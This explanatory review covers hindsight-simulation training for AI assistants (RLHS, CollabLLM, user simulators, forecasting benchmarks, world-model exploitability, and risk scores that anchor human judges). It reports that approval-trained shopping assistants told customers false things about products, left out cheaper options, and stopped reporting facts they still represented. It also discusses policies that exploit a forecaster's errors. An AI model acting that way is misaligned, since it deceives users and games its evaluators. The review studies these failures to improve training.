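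The argument also requires the advice to be separate from the action. The January 2025 version of *RLHS* defined hindsight by real outcomes and assumed that the AI's output does not affect how the world responds to a given human action. This assumption fits shopping advice, because a television has the same resolution whatever the assistant writes about it. It fits a database migration plan less well, because the user's action is to carry out the plan. The world model needs the plan as input to predict the result, and that input includes any reassuring sentences the policy has put around the steps. To avoid this, a developer could first have another model reduce the plan to a list of commands, or run the commands on a test copy of the database. The RLHS experiments do not cover this kind of advice.

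People also differ in what they want and how much risk they will accept, so the same outcome can please one user and disappoint another. The researchers suggest tailoring future simulations to individual users.

### How far ahead the simulation has to look

Every simulation stops somewhere, and the labeler doesn't see what happens afterwards. The researchers bound the error this causes. At each missing step, the rewards under two policies can differ by at most $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$, the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. Adding up the discounted gaps for all steps after $N$ gives

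$$\sum_{k=N+1}^{\infty} \gamma^k (r_{\max}-r_{\min}) = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

The difference between two policies over $N$ steps of hindsight is therefore always within this bound of their difference over the whole future. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward range of 1, the bound is about 3.1 at $N = 10$ and 0.13 at $N = 40$. Two policies can differ by at most 10 in total under these assumptions, so the possible error at $N = 10$ is still large.

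The same bound applies to individual labels. Suppose the consequences of one piece of advice are better than those of another by 1 in total, and the labeler follows the Bradley-Terry model on that scale. With unlimited hindsight, the labeler would choose the better advice 73% of the time. With 40 steps of hindsight, the bound guarantees a rate between 70% and 76%. With ten steps, it guarantees only a rate between 11% and 98%.

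The bound covers only the error from stopping early and assumes that the simulated steps are correct. A longer simulation reduces that error but increases the possible error from the simulation itself. If the world model's expected reward can be off by 0.05 at every step, the simulation errors in a comparison of two policies can add up to about 0.69 at $N = 10$ and 0.99 at $N = 40$. At 40 steps, this is more than seven times the possible error from stopping early.

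The horizon hardly matters in the shopping experiments, because the outcome is settled once the customer learns whether the purchase has the required feature.

### Training in a simulated shop

The marketplace has ten product categories. Each product has eight features, and the assistant's table lists each as present, absent or unspecified. The researchers also built a restaurant setting and an online-course setting in the same way. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and gave the feedback. Each preference pair took four steps to produce.

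1. The simulated customer, who has a requirement and sometimes also wants the lowest price, talks to the assistants of two stores.
2. After each conversation, the customer chooses one of the store's three items or buys nothing.
3. The world model supplies the outcome, and the customer learns whether the chosen item meets the requirement.
4. The customer chooses the store with the more satisfactory service.

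Ordinary RLHF with immediate feedback skips the third step. The researchers call their version partial hindsight because the customer learns nothing new about the items they didn't buy.

They produced 11,000 preference pairs and used them to train two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as assistants. One method, PPO, follows the standard procedure with a reward model. The other, DPO, directly raises the probability of the preferred responses relative to the rejected ones, without a reward model.

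The evaluation compared satisfaction, a rating from 1 to 5 rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with true utility. True utility uses the values from the television example, except that for customers who want a low price, the utility of a suitable purchase is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price they paid. The results for Llama-2-7b follow.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
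|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 corresponds to about 4.9 out of 5. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, and its utility is −1. An average of −0.71 therefore means at least 71% of these customers bought something without the feature they required, which left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

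Hindsight made the average utility positive, but 0.18 is still modest. An assistant that talked every customer out of buying would score 0, but even a perfect assistant could not reach 1, because some shops stock nothing suitable.

The most important result in practice is that using the assistant's own model as the simulator lowered utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, a drop barely larger than the reported uncertainty. This suggests that a developer may not need a stronger model to make the forecasts. But the task required little forecasting, because the outcomes were simple checks against a product table, such as whether a television has 8K, and real advice seldom comes with such a table.

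The trained assistant also sometimes gave misleading advice that partial hindsight did not expose. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and, on checking, would find that it did have adjustable racks. The purchase scored about 0.81 by the researchers' formula, but the customer's hindsight did not reveal that the other dishwasher was $180 cheaper. To catch this, the labeler would need a forecast for the options the customer did not choose.

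Hindsight also outperformed immediate feedback in the restaurant and course settings. Both settings have the same structure as the shop, with hidden features that the assistant can describe truthfully or not, so they only partly test whether the method works for other kinds of advice.

A language model labeled the training data in place of people. To check its judgments, the researchers asked 30 people for each of ten training scenarios which of two stores they preferred. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but a model with a true agreement rate of 75% would still match all ten about one time in eighteen.

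### People using the finished assistants

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8b, trained by DPO with either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Each version was tested in the same ten scenarios, with ten people per scenario. Participants received a requirement and could ask about the feature or the price. The software displayed answers that the assistant had generated in advance. Participants decided what to buy, if anything, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate measures how often buyers regretted the purchase.

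| Measure | Trained with immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Buyers rated the two assistants about equally before they knew what they had bought, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The ratings diverged only afterward, which is direct evidence that foresight feedback can miss a large difference in quality.

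People's first ratings were also correlated with their true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight ($p = 0.0005$), but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other assistant ($p = 0.47$). Immediate approval was therefore close to useless as a guide to true utility unless the assistant was truthful. Across the ten scenarios, the rate of false statements fell from 80% to 0%.

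The differences between the assistants are large, and the reported p-values are tiny ($4 \times 10^{-8}$ for both the second rating and true utility). But the tests treat each participant as an independent data point, even though participants in the same scenario chose from the same prepared answers. With only ten scenarios, the study is much stronger evidence about those conversations than about shopping assistants in general. Participants were also assigned a requirement and had no money at stake.

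The study shows that people preferred the hindsight-trained model once they knew the facts. Participants saw true outcomes, so the study doesn't test how people label when they see simulated ones. Labelers may trust a wrong simulation just as much as a true outcome, and research on anchoring gives some reason to expect this. The researchers did not measure how much a wrong simulation would change people's judgments.

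### Effects outside the shop

Training in the marketplace also affected the assistants' performance on unrelated tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular falsehoods, training with hindsight raised the original model's score, while training with immediate feedback lowered it. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize invented content in answers, dialogues and summaries. A test from the TrustLLM collection measures how well a model's answers about acceptable uses of private information correlate with the benchmark's reference answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

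| Test | Original model | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering (accuracy) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue (accuracy) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summarization (accuracy) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, use of private information (correlation) | 0.615 | 0.603 | 0.664 |

In question answering and summarization, most of the gap between the two trained versions arises because the version trained without hindsight got worse. The hindsight-trained version scored only one and two points higher than the original model. Its gains in dialogue and privacy are larger, but still small. These results suggest that a model taught to mislead customers may become less reliable elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence that hindsight training makes a model more honest in general.

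### Losing the truth or ignoring it

A model that makes more false claims after training may no longer represent the facts, or it may still represent them but not report them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated this using the marketplace from RLHS and its assistants trained on immediate feedback. For each scenario, they marked the required feature of the cheapest item as present, absent or unspecified in the assistant's table, and counted how often the assistant claimed that the item had it.

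| Feature in the assistant's table | Claims that the item has it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between the table and the model's claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the answers to a multiple-choice question. They concluded that these beliefs had changed much less than its claims, so the model had mainly stopped reporting what it represented as true.

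This helps explain why an assistant's own model can work as the simulator. Training for approval may corrupt what the assistant tells customers more than its internal representation of the products. If so, the model may still give a usable forecast when queried separately, without the customer or the sales conversation. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it would fail if the training also rewarded the forecasts.

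Unspecified features are a harder case. After training, the assistant made unfounded positive claims about them even more often than about absent features. A simulator that has only the same table can't determine the outcome either, so a single simulated outcome presents a guess as fact.

*Machine Bullshit* confirms the harm from immediate feedback in more detail, but it is not an independent replication, because most of its authors also worked on RLHS and it uses the same trained models. It does not retest hindsight training, and no other group appears to have repeated the original experiment.

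### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Several related methods simulate how a conversation will continue. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) does this for ambiguous requests. When people compare a direct answer with a clarifying question, the answer looks more useful because the question hasn't yet produced anything. The method simulates the user's reply and the model's final answer, and annotators judge whether that answer fits what they meant. If there is a tie, they choose the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needless questions. In the training data, simulated users took the annotators' place.

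Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer collaborations on documents, code and math. The method scores a response $m_j$ by the average quality of the conversations that could follow:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\left[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\right].$$

Here $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the response, $f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The score $R^*$ rewards a final result that matches a reference solution, adds a language model's rating of qualities such as engagement, and subtracts a penalty for length. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. Computing the score requires neither a labeler nor a reward model.

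In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote code that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The simulated user corrected it, but the final code was still wrong. The CollabLLM version first asked what the user wanted and ended up with code that passed every test. A language model that judged only how helpful the first responses were rated the premature code higher, while a score based on the next two or three turns strongly favored the question. Wu and colleagues found that simulating two turns gave a good balance between quality and the amount of computation.

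The trained model had a pass rate of 13.0% on coding problems and an accuracy of 16.5% on math problems, compared with 11.0% and 12.5% for a model instructed to ask questions. Its largest relative gains were in interactivity as judged by a language model, a measure close to what the training rewarded. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% relative to the original model. Those satisfaction ratings depended less on prediction than ratings of shopping advice do, because the writers could read the finished document.

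On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%.

CollabLLM lacks RLHS's decoupling. Its simulated user reads the conversation before reacting to it, so persuasive text can influence the simulated future. The reference solution limits the damage, because incorrect code fails the tests even if the simulated user likes it, but open-ended advice has no reference solution.

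### When simulated users are too cooperative

Both RLHS and CollabLLM have a language model play the user, so their forecasts can be wrong about people as well as about products or code. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much errors about people matter. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a user, as in most earlier work. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

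Next, 283 people compared the assistants side by side on writing tasks, using the CollabLLM study's protocol. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The one trained with the more realistic user won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the other trained assistant.

The failure was hard to see in simulation. The weaker assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing user it had trained with, almost the same as the better assistant's 88.7. With the realistic user, it fell to 72.9, while the better assistant scored 82.5. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write clear, predictable messages, so the weaker assistant had little practice with people who are vague or leave things out.

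These results don't directly contradict CollabLLM's. Suh and colleagues used a different assistant and reward, and their judges scored conversations without a reference solution. Their participants also gave immediate feedback by choosing between responses at each turn. But the study shows that an assistant can improve greatly with simulated users without improving for real ones.

Simulated outcomes can mislead a labeler if the simulated user follows instructions better than a real user would. A confusing migration plan may succeed in simulation because the simulated engineer carries out every step correctly, where a real one would skip a step. People's decisions in RLHS's shop were easy to predict because they mostly bought the cheapest item that seemed to meet the requirement. Longer and more complicated advice leaves more room for the simulation to mispredict what users do.

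More capable models may not solve this by themselves. RLHS expects its method to benefit as world models improve. In Suh and colleagues' tests, however, using larger and newer models as role-playing users did not significantly improve the trained assistants. Larger simulators did help when they were trained on real messages. On a benchmark of real user requests, the trained assistant's win rate over the original rose from 67.9% with a 7-billion-parameter simulator to 75.0% with a 32-billion-parameter one. A model with better general ability may be able to predict whether a command will delete a table, but predicting whether a tired engineer will run that command seems to require data on what people actually do.

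## How accurate the forecasts are, and how their errors get selected

Forecasts of public events have the longest record of testing, because anyone can check the answers later. ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting such events. Half of each score comes from questions that a program generates from data such as economic statistics and share prices, and half comes from questions on prediction platforms. One platform question, quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, was whether US health authorities would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

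The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081.

That gap has since closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. It splits each question into parts, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

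The superforecasters in this comparison last gave predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their performance. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasting, objects in *Not So Fast* to using these old forecasts as a baseline. But a contest with current human forecasts gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.935$). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

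Parity on these questions is a real achievement, but ForecastBench gives forecasters of market questions the current market price, which already combines many people's opinions. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, human or AI, reliably beat that price. A forecaster predicting the results of advice would lack this help, because no market trades on whether a particular company's database migration will succeed.

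### Only one branch happens

A labeler comparing two plans needs a conditional forecast for each. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions.

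Even an accurate conditional forecast can predict the wrong thing. Suppose companies mostly use staged migrations for large databases and quick ones for small databases, and past records look like this.

| | Large databases | Small databases | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged migration | 90 tried, 70% succeeded | 10 tried, 95% succeeded | 72.5% |
| Quick migration | 10 tried, 50% succeeded | 90 tried, 90% succeeded | 86% |

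A forecaster given only the method a company used should predict 86% for the quick method, and that prediction will be sound as long as companies keep choosing methods as they do now. But the staged method is better for databases of either size. The labeler needs a causal forecast of what would happen if this company used each method. Alexander suggests approximating one by conditioning on many more variables, starting here with database size. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

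Forecast accuracy is hard to study because only the chosen option gets carried out. For example, a company migrates its database once, so if it follows plan A, the forecast for plan B can't be checked. Recommendation data has the same gap. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, trained a model on records from a short-video platform to predict how a user would react to any video. The records can be used to check a prediction about the video the user saw, but they don't show how the same user would have reacted to a different video at that moment.

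Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid this problem by using a computer game. A forecaster reads a report on a game of Freeciv, in which civilizations compete for territory, and answers questions about later turns. The researchers then run the game and score the answers. They can also copy the saved game, change one thing and run the copy to observe the answer to an "if" question.

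In one pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question contained an "if" clause that changed nothing. When the clause switched a civilization's government to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than always answering 50%. The model could therefore handle the conditional wording but misjudged the effects of the change. Still, after reading about the change, all nine models in the main comparison gave forecasts closer to the outcome than their original ones. Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations, and the models date from 2025.

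*WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which uses simulators of real systems to test forecasts under changed conditions, found a related weakness. Frontier language models did best overall, but every model's skill dropped sharply when the future was novel instead of a repeat of the past. Novel futures are the more relevant case here because advice often proposes something the user hasn't tried.

Forecasters in the game also tended to underestimate bad outcomes. They gave a range for quantities such as a civilization's treasury, including a low value that the result should fall below only 10% of the time. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasury results fell below it. Labelers who treated that low value as close to the worst case would often approve plans with much larger possible losses than they realized.

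### Simulated people and imagined robots

Suh and colleagues found that language models playing the user tend to be more cooperative than real people. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested a possible cause, which is that the description of the user leaves too much out and the simulator fills the gaps with generic behavior. They had a model describe a user from a recorded conversation and gave the description to a simulator. A language model then scored, from 1 to 10, how closely the simulated user behaved like the original.

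The first descriptions produced an average score of 3.41, which rose to 4.93 after one round of feedback on what the simulation had got wrong and to 6.10 after ten rounds. Better descriptions help, but these came from the same conversation that the simulator had to reproduce, which makes the task easier than forecasting. A forecaster may have only a single message from someone asking for advice for the first time. Mehri and colleagues found that their trained description writer also improved simulations of users on unseen tasks, which is closer to what a forecaster needs.

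World models for robots are also limited in how far ahead their imagined rollouts remain useful for choosing actions. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured this at moments taken from successful demonstrations. It ranked the expert's next actions against 100 random alternatives by how close the world model predicted each would bring the robot to a target. With five-step rollouts, the expert's actions reliably ranked near the top only if the target was at most five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps.

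Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range, but predicting all the way to the target extended it to at least twenty steps. The researchers then replaced the world model with the real simulator, whose predictions are perfect. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away. The problem was how to score an unfinished rollout, because a robot may first have to move its gripper away from the target to pick something up, and a good start can then score badly.

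In the same way, a perfect forecast of how the data will be copied won't show a labeler that a migration plan fails when the company switches to the new servers. A world model can still help within the range it forecasts. When Alrasheed and colleagues used one to choose among eight actions proposed by an existing robot policy, the success rate rose from 65% to 77%.

### A long list of consequences is not a forecast

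Language models are good at thinking of things that might happen. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues tested this in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (CHI 2026) with the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants list the direct consequences of a new technology, then the consequences of those, and so on, up to effects on society as a whole. The four technologies were a chatbot companion, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a conceptual "death app" for the end of life. In one chain for the griefbot, families talked to the avatar every day, which led to lawsuits over its misuse and then to overloaded courts.

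The researchers ran simulated participants 30 times for each technology, which produced between 86 and 110 consequences per technology. They condensed these into 27 to 47 distinct risks per technology. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the same exercise, some with AI suggestions available. Another 290 experts then rated the results. Of these, 170 rated 103 risks from the simulated participants, and 120 rated 89 risks from the human participants.

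The agents' risks were more often systemic, meaning that they spread through institutions or society. For one technology, only 24% of the human participants' risks were systemic. Experts who did the exercise identified fewer risks than the agents, but raters judged the experts' risks more likely. Laypeople raised concerns with more emotional weight. Different people rated the two sets of risks, so some of the difference could come from the raters. The likelihood ratings are also opinions about events that mostly haven't had time to happen, so nobody can yet say whether the experts' risks are in fact more likely.

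The study supports using models to broaden what a labeler considers, but it gives no reason to trust the probabilities that models attach to the consequences they list. A well-told chain of consequences is often less likely than it sounds. If each of three steps has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a chance of $0.6^3$, or about 22%. A labeler who reads a hundred such chains without probabilities can only weigh them by how plausible or alarming each one sounds.

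Forecasters therefore also need to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. To choose between plans, the labeler needs forecasts that rank them correctly, which calibration doesn't guarantee. If three quarters of all migrations succeed, a forecaster that gives every migration a 75% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the labeler choose between two of them.

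### Model exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition of model exploitation on ranking. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, with later rewards discounted, if the world behaves as described by $T$. Let $T$ be the real world and $T'$ the world model. The two are exploitable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

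$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

In words, one policy is actually better, but the world model ranks the other one higher. A world model can make many errors without misranking policies. For example, if it underestimates every policy's reward by the same amount, its ranking is still correct.

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The main theorem covers any set that contains at least one policy and every slight adjustment of its probabilities. For any such set, the world model and reality are exploitable unless they rank the policies in the same order or one of them rates every policy the same, which makes it useless for choosing between them.

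The proof uses small adjustments to a policy. At any policy, one direction of adjustment increases the real reward fastest, and one increases the reward predicted by the world model fastest. If these directions differ at all, some adjustment raises the predicted reward but lowers the real reward, so the policies just before and after it form a reversed pair. Avoiding such pairs requires the two directions to agree throughout the region, and the paper proves that the two rankings must then be identical everywhere.

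The theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best achievable reward, however small that distance is, so reversals are not limited to terrible policies that nobody would use. It holds for nearly deterministic policies too.

Limiting the developer to a finite list of policies does not solve the problem in general. For the related problem of flawed reward functions, earlier work proved that, under mild conditions, any finite list has some reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair (for instance, by treating two unequal policies as tied). The paper shows that world models have no such guarantee. In its counterexample with three policies, one earns the full reward at every step however the world behaves, another earns nothing, and the third always falls in between. Every world model therefore ranks the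 three policies the same way, so none can give a different ranking that reverses no pair.

Nothing goes wrong in that example because no pair is reversed. The result removes a guarantee for finite lists but doesn't show that they are dangerous. If the forecasts for two migration plans are each off by at most 0.1, they can't reverse a true difference of more than 0.2. Such forecasts can't reverse the order of plans with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, but they could reverse the order of plans at 0.9 and 0.8.

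### The safe horizon

Tiny reversals do little harm, so the paper also defines a weaker condition. A world model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality and the other is better by more than $\varepsilon$ under the world model. Whether this can happen depends on how wrong the world model is at each step and how many steps matter.

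Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability of what happens next, over all situations and actions. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no pair of policies is $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

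One of the paper's examples has $\delta = 0.14$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the effective horizon is 10. Setting $\varepsilon = 5.58$ gives

$$H = \frac{6.58 + \sqrt{20.98 + 159.43}}{2} \approx \frac{6.58 + 13.43}{2} \approx 10.$$

The formula therefore rules out only reversals larger than 5.58, when the highest possible total reward is 10. With the same world model, ruling out reversals larger than 0.5 would shorten the safe horizon to about 2.7 steps. Ruling them out over 10 steps would require $\delta$ to be about 0.006, an error of at most 0.6 percentage points in any situation, which is far more accuracy than a forecaster of human behavior can achieve.

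The formula gives a worst case, and actual reversals can be much smaller. The paper compares four world models at this horizon, using policies that differ in a single setting.

| World model | Error $\delta$ | Largest actual reversal | Reversal the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates every policy the same | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Ranks policies correctly | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Exploitable, first example | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
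| Exploitable, second example | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The third world model is less accurate than the fourth, but its largest reversal is less than a sixth as big, because the size of a reversal depends on where the errors fall. The paper constructs a case that reaches the formula's limit exactly, so the formula can't be improved using $\delta$ alone. A developer who wants a better guarantee needs to know something else about the errors, and even measuring $\delta$ requires knowing how the real world behaves.

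### How selection finds honest mistakes

This can happen even if the policy isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a policy writes many migration plans, each with a 0.6 probability of success. A separate forecaster estimates each probability with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. The developer keeps the plan with the highest forecast.

| Plans written | Average forecast for the chosen plan | Its real chance of success |
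|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The forecaster is unbiased across all the plans but badly overoptimistic about the chosen one, because choosing the highest forecast favors plans whose chances were overestimated. Real plans also differ in quality, so choosing this way usually still helps. If the true probabilities vary as much as the errors do, the best of ten forecasts averages about 82%, and the plan behind it succeeds about 71% of the time. That is about 11 points better than 60%, or half the forecast improvement.

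Labelers pass these errors on in proportion to how much they rely on the forecast. If they give it half the weight in their final estimate, half of each error remains. Reinforcement learning then repeats the selection over many rounds, and it can learn from the errors that recur. Say the forecaster tends to overlook the time it takes to copy data between distant data centers. Plans that depend on such copying get forecasts that are too high, labelers prefer them a little more often, and the policy gradually writes more of them. The policy doesn't need to know that a forecaster exists. (It can also learn to word its plans so as to influence the forecast, which is a separate problem.)

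A policy can more easily learn to exploit a forecaster's mistakes if the forecaster never changes, because the mistakes stay the same. Li and colleagues froze their model of video users while training a small recommendation policy against it. The policy nevertheless matched or beat much larger language models on recommendation tests using real product and business reviews, so optimizing against an imperfect forecaster can evidently produce real gains. Whether the gains continue depends on how hard the policy optimizes and how long the forecaster's mistakes go uncorrected.

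### From the theorem to batches of labels

The theorem about large policy sets doesn't strictly apply to a language model. It requires every probability to be separately adjustable, and a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts to respond to. But the reasoning about small adjustments still holds for the adjustments the model can make. A reversal exists unless the direction that most improves predicted reward is exactly the direction that most improves real reward. With billions of parameters and an imperfect forecaster, the two directions are very unlikely to match exactly.

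Training may not exploit a reversed pair even if one exists. A small step along the gradient of the predicted reward also raises the real reward if the gradients of the two are less than 90 degrees apart. Early in training they probably are, since plans that skip the backup or name the wrong server score badly on both. The risk grows once the policy has made the obvious improvements and can raise the predicted reward further mostly through errors in the forecast.

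The forecaster also affects the policy only indirectly, through the labels. Labelers compare a limited number of outputs, catch some errors and don't always follow the forecast. The reward model learns only the patterns that appear in those comparisons, and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model slows the policy's drift. Within one batch, a wrong forecast does harm only if it changes a labeler's choice.

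A forecaster can become less reliable over successive batches even if it doesn't change, because training changes the plans it sees. Suppose 2% of the plans in the first batch contain a flaw that the forecaster misses, and each round of training doubles the odds that a plan contains it. After five rounds, about 40% of the plans do, though a test on the first batch would have found the forecaster 98% reliable on this point. To notice the decline, the developer has to keep testing the forecaster on plans from the current policy, for example by running a random sample from every batch on a copy of the database. The developer also has to keep repairing the forecaster as the policy changes. RENEW does this by collecting new labels where its world models disagree, but the models won't disagree about a flaw that they all miss.

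## How a displayed prediction pulls human judgment

A forecaster's mistakes enter the training data only to the extent that labelers follow its forecasts. For years, staff in courts, hospitals and welfare agencies have often seen a prediction before making a decision. The closest parallel is the pretrial risk score, which predicts what a defendant will do if a judge releases them.

### Risk scores in a Wisconsin courtroom

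In Dane County, Wisconsin, people appear before a judge shortly after their arrest. The judge chooses between a signature bond, which costs the person nothing, and cash bail, which the person must deposit to go free. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a randomized trial of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

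In the 1,891 cases analyzed, the judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge had seen it and 69.9% of the time when the judge had not. Displaying the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, a little under a fifth of the 30.1% of cases in which the judge would otherwise have disagreed.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. The researchers solved this problem with a subtraction. Call bail unnecessary if the person would have behaved well without it. In each half of the trial,

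$$\text{unnecessary bail} = \text{would behave well on a signature bond} - \text{got a signature bond and behaved well},$$

where each term is a share of all cases. The first term on the right is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves, apart from chance. It therefore cancels when the researchers subtract one half's figure from the other's. The opposite mistake, releasing someone who then commits a crime, is visible directly. Displaying the recommendation did not significantly change the rate of either mistake, and the judge did not become better at overruling it in the right cases. Following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail.

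*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the trial's final report. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the tool was available and 58% when it wasn't. Yet across all cases, 28% of people in one half of the trial and 27% in the other went on to new criminal activity. The researchers' best guess is that this happened because the scores did not separate risky from safe people well and because bail changed the behavior of only about 5% of people. The first reason could also apply to labeling, since a forecast that carries little information can still change people's choices.

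### A stronger pull on lay people

An older experiment measured the pull more precisely. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people on a crowd-work website to predict how likely defendants were to miss court or be rearrested. Each participant read 25 short profiles and earned more for accurate predictions. A control group saw only the profiles, while the other group also saw a risk score. For each defendant, the researchers calculated the score's influence,

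$$I = \frac{t-c}{r-c},$$

where $r$ is the risk score, $c$ is the control group's average prediction and $t$ is the average prediction of people who saw the score. This is the weight $w$ from the migration example, measured by comparing two groups. It averaged 0.61. If the control group said 30% and the score was 50%, people who saw the score would typically say about 42%.

This pull made predictions more accurate. On the Brier scale, the control group averaged 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. People who saw the score averaged 0.214, and the score alone got 0.193. Most participants would have done better by copying it. They had little idea of this, because their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 defendants. People who were more confident in their own predictions did worse.

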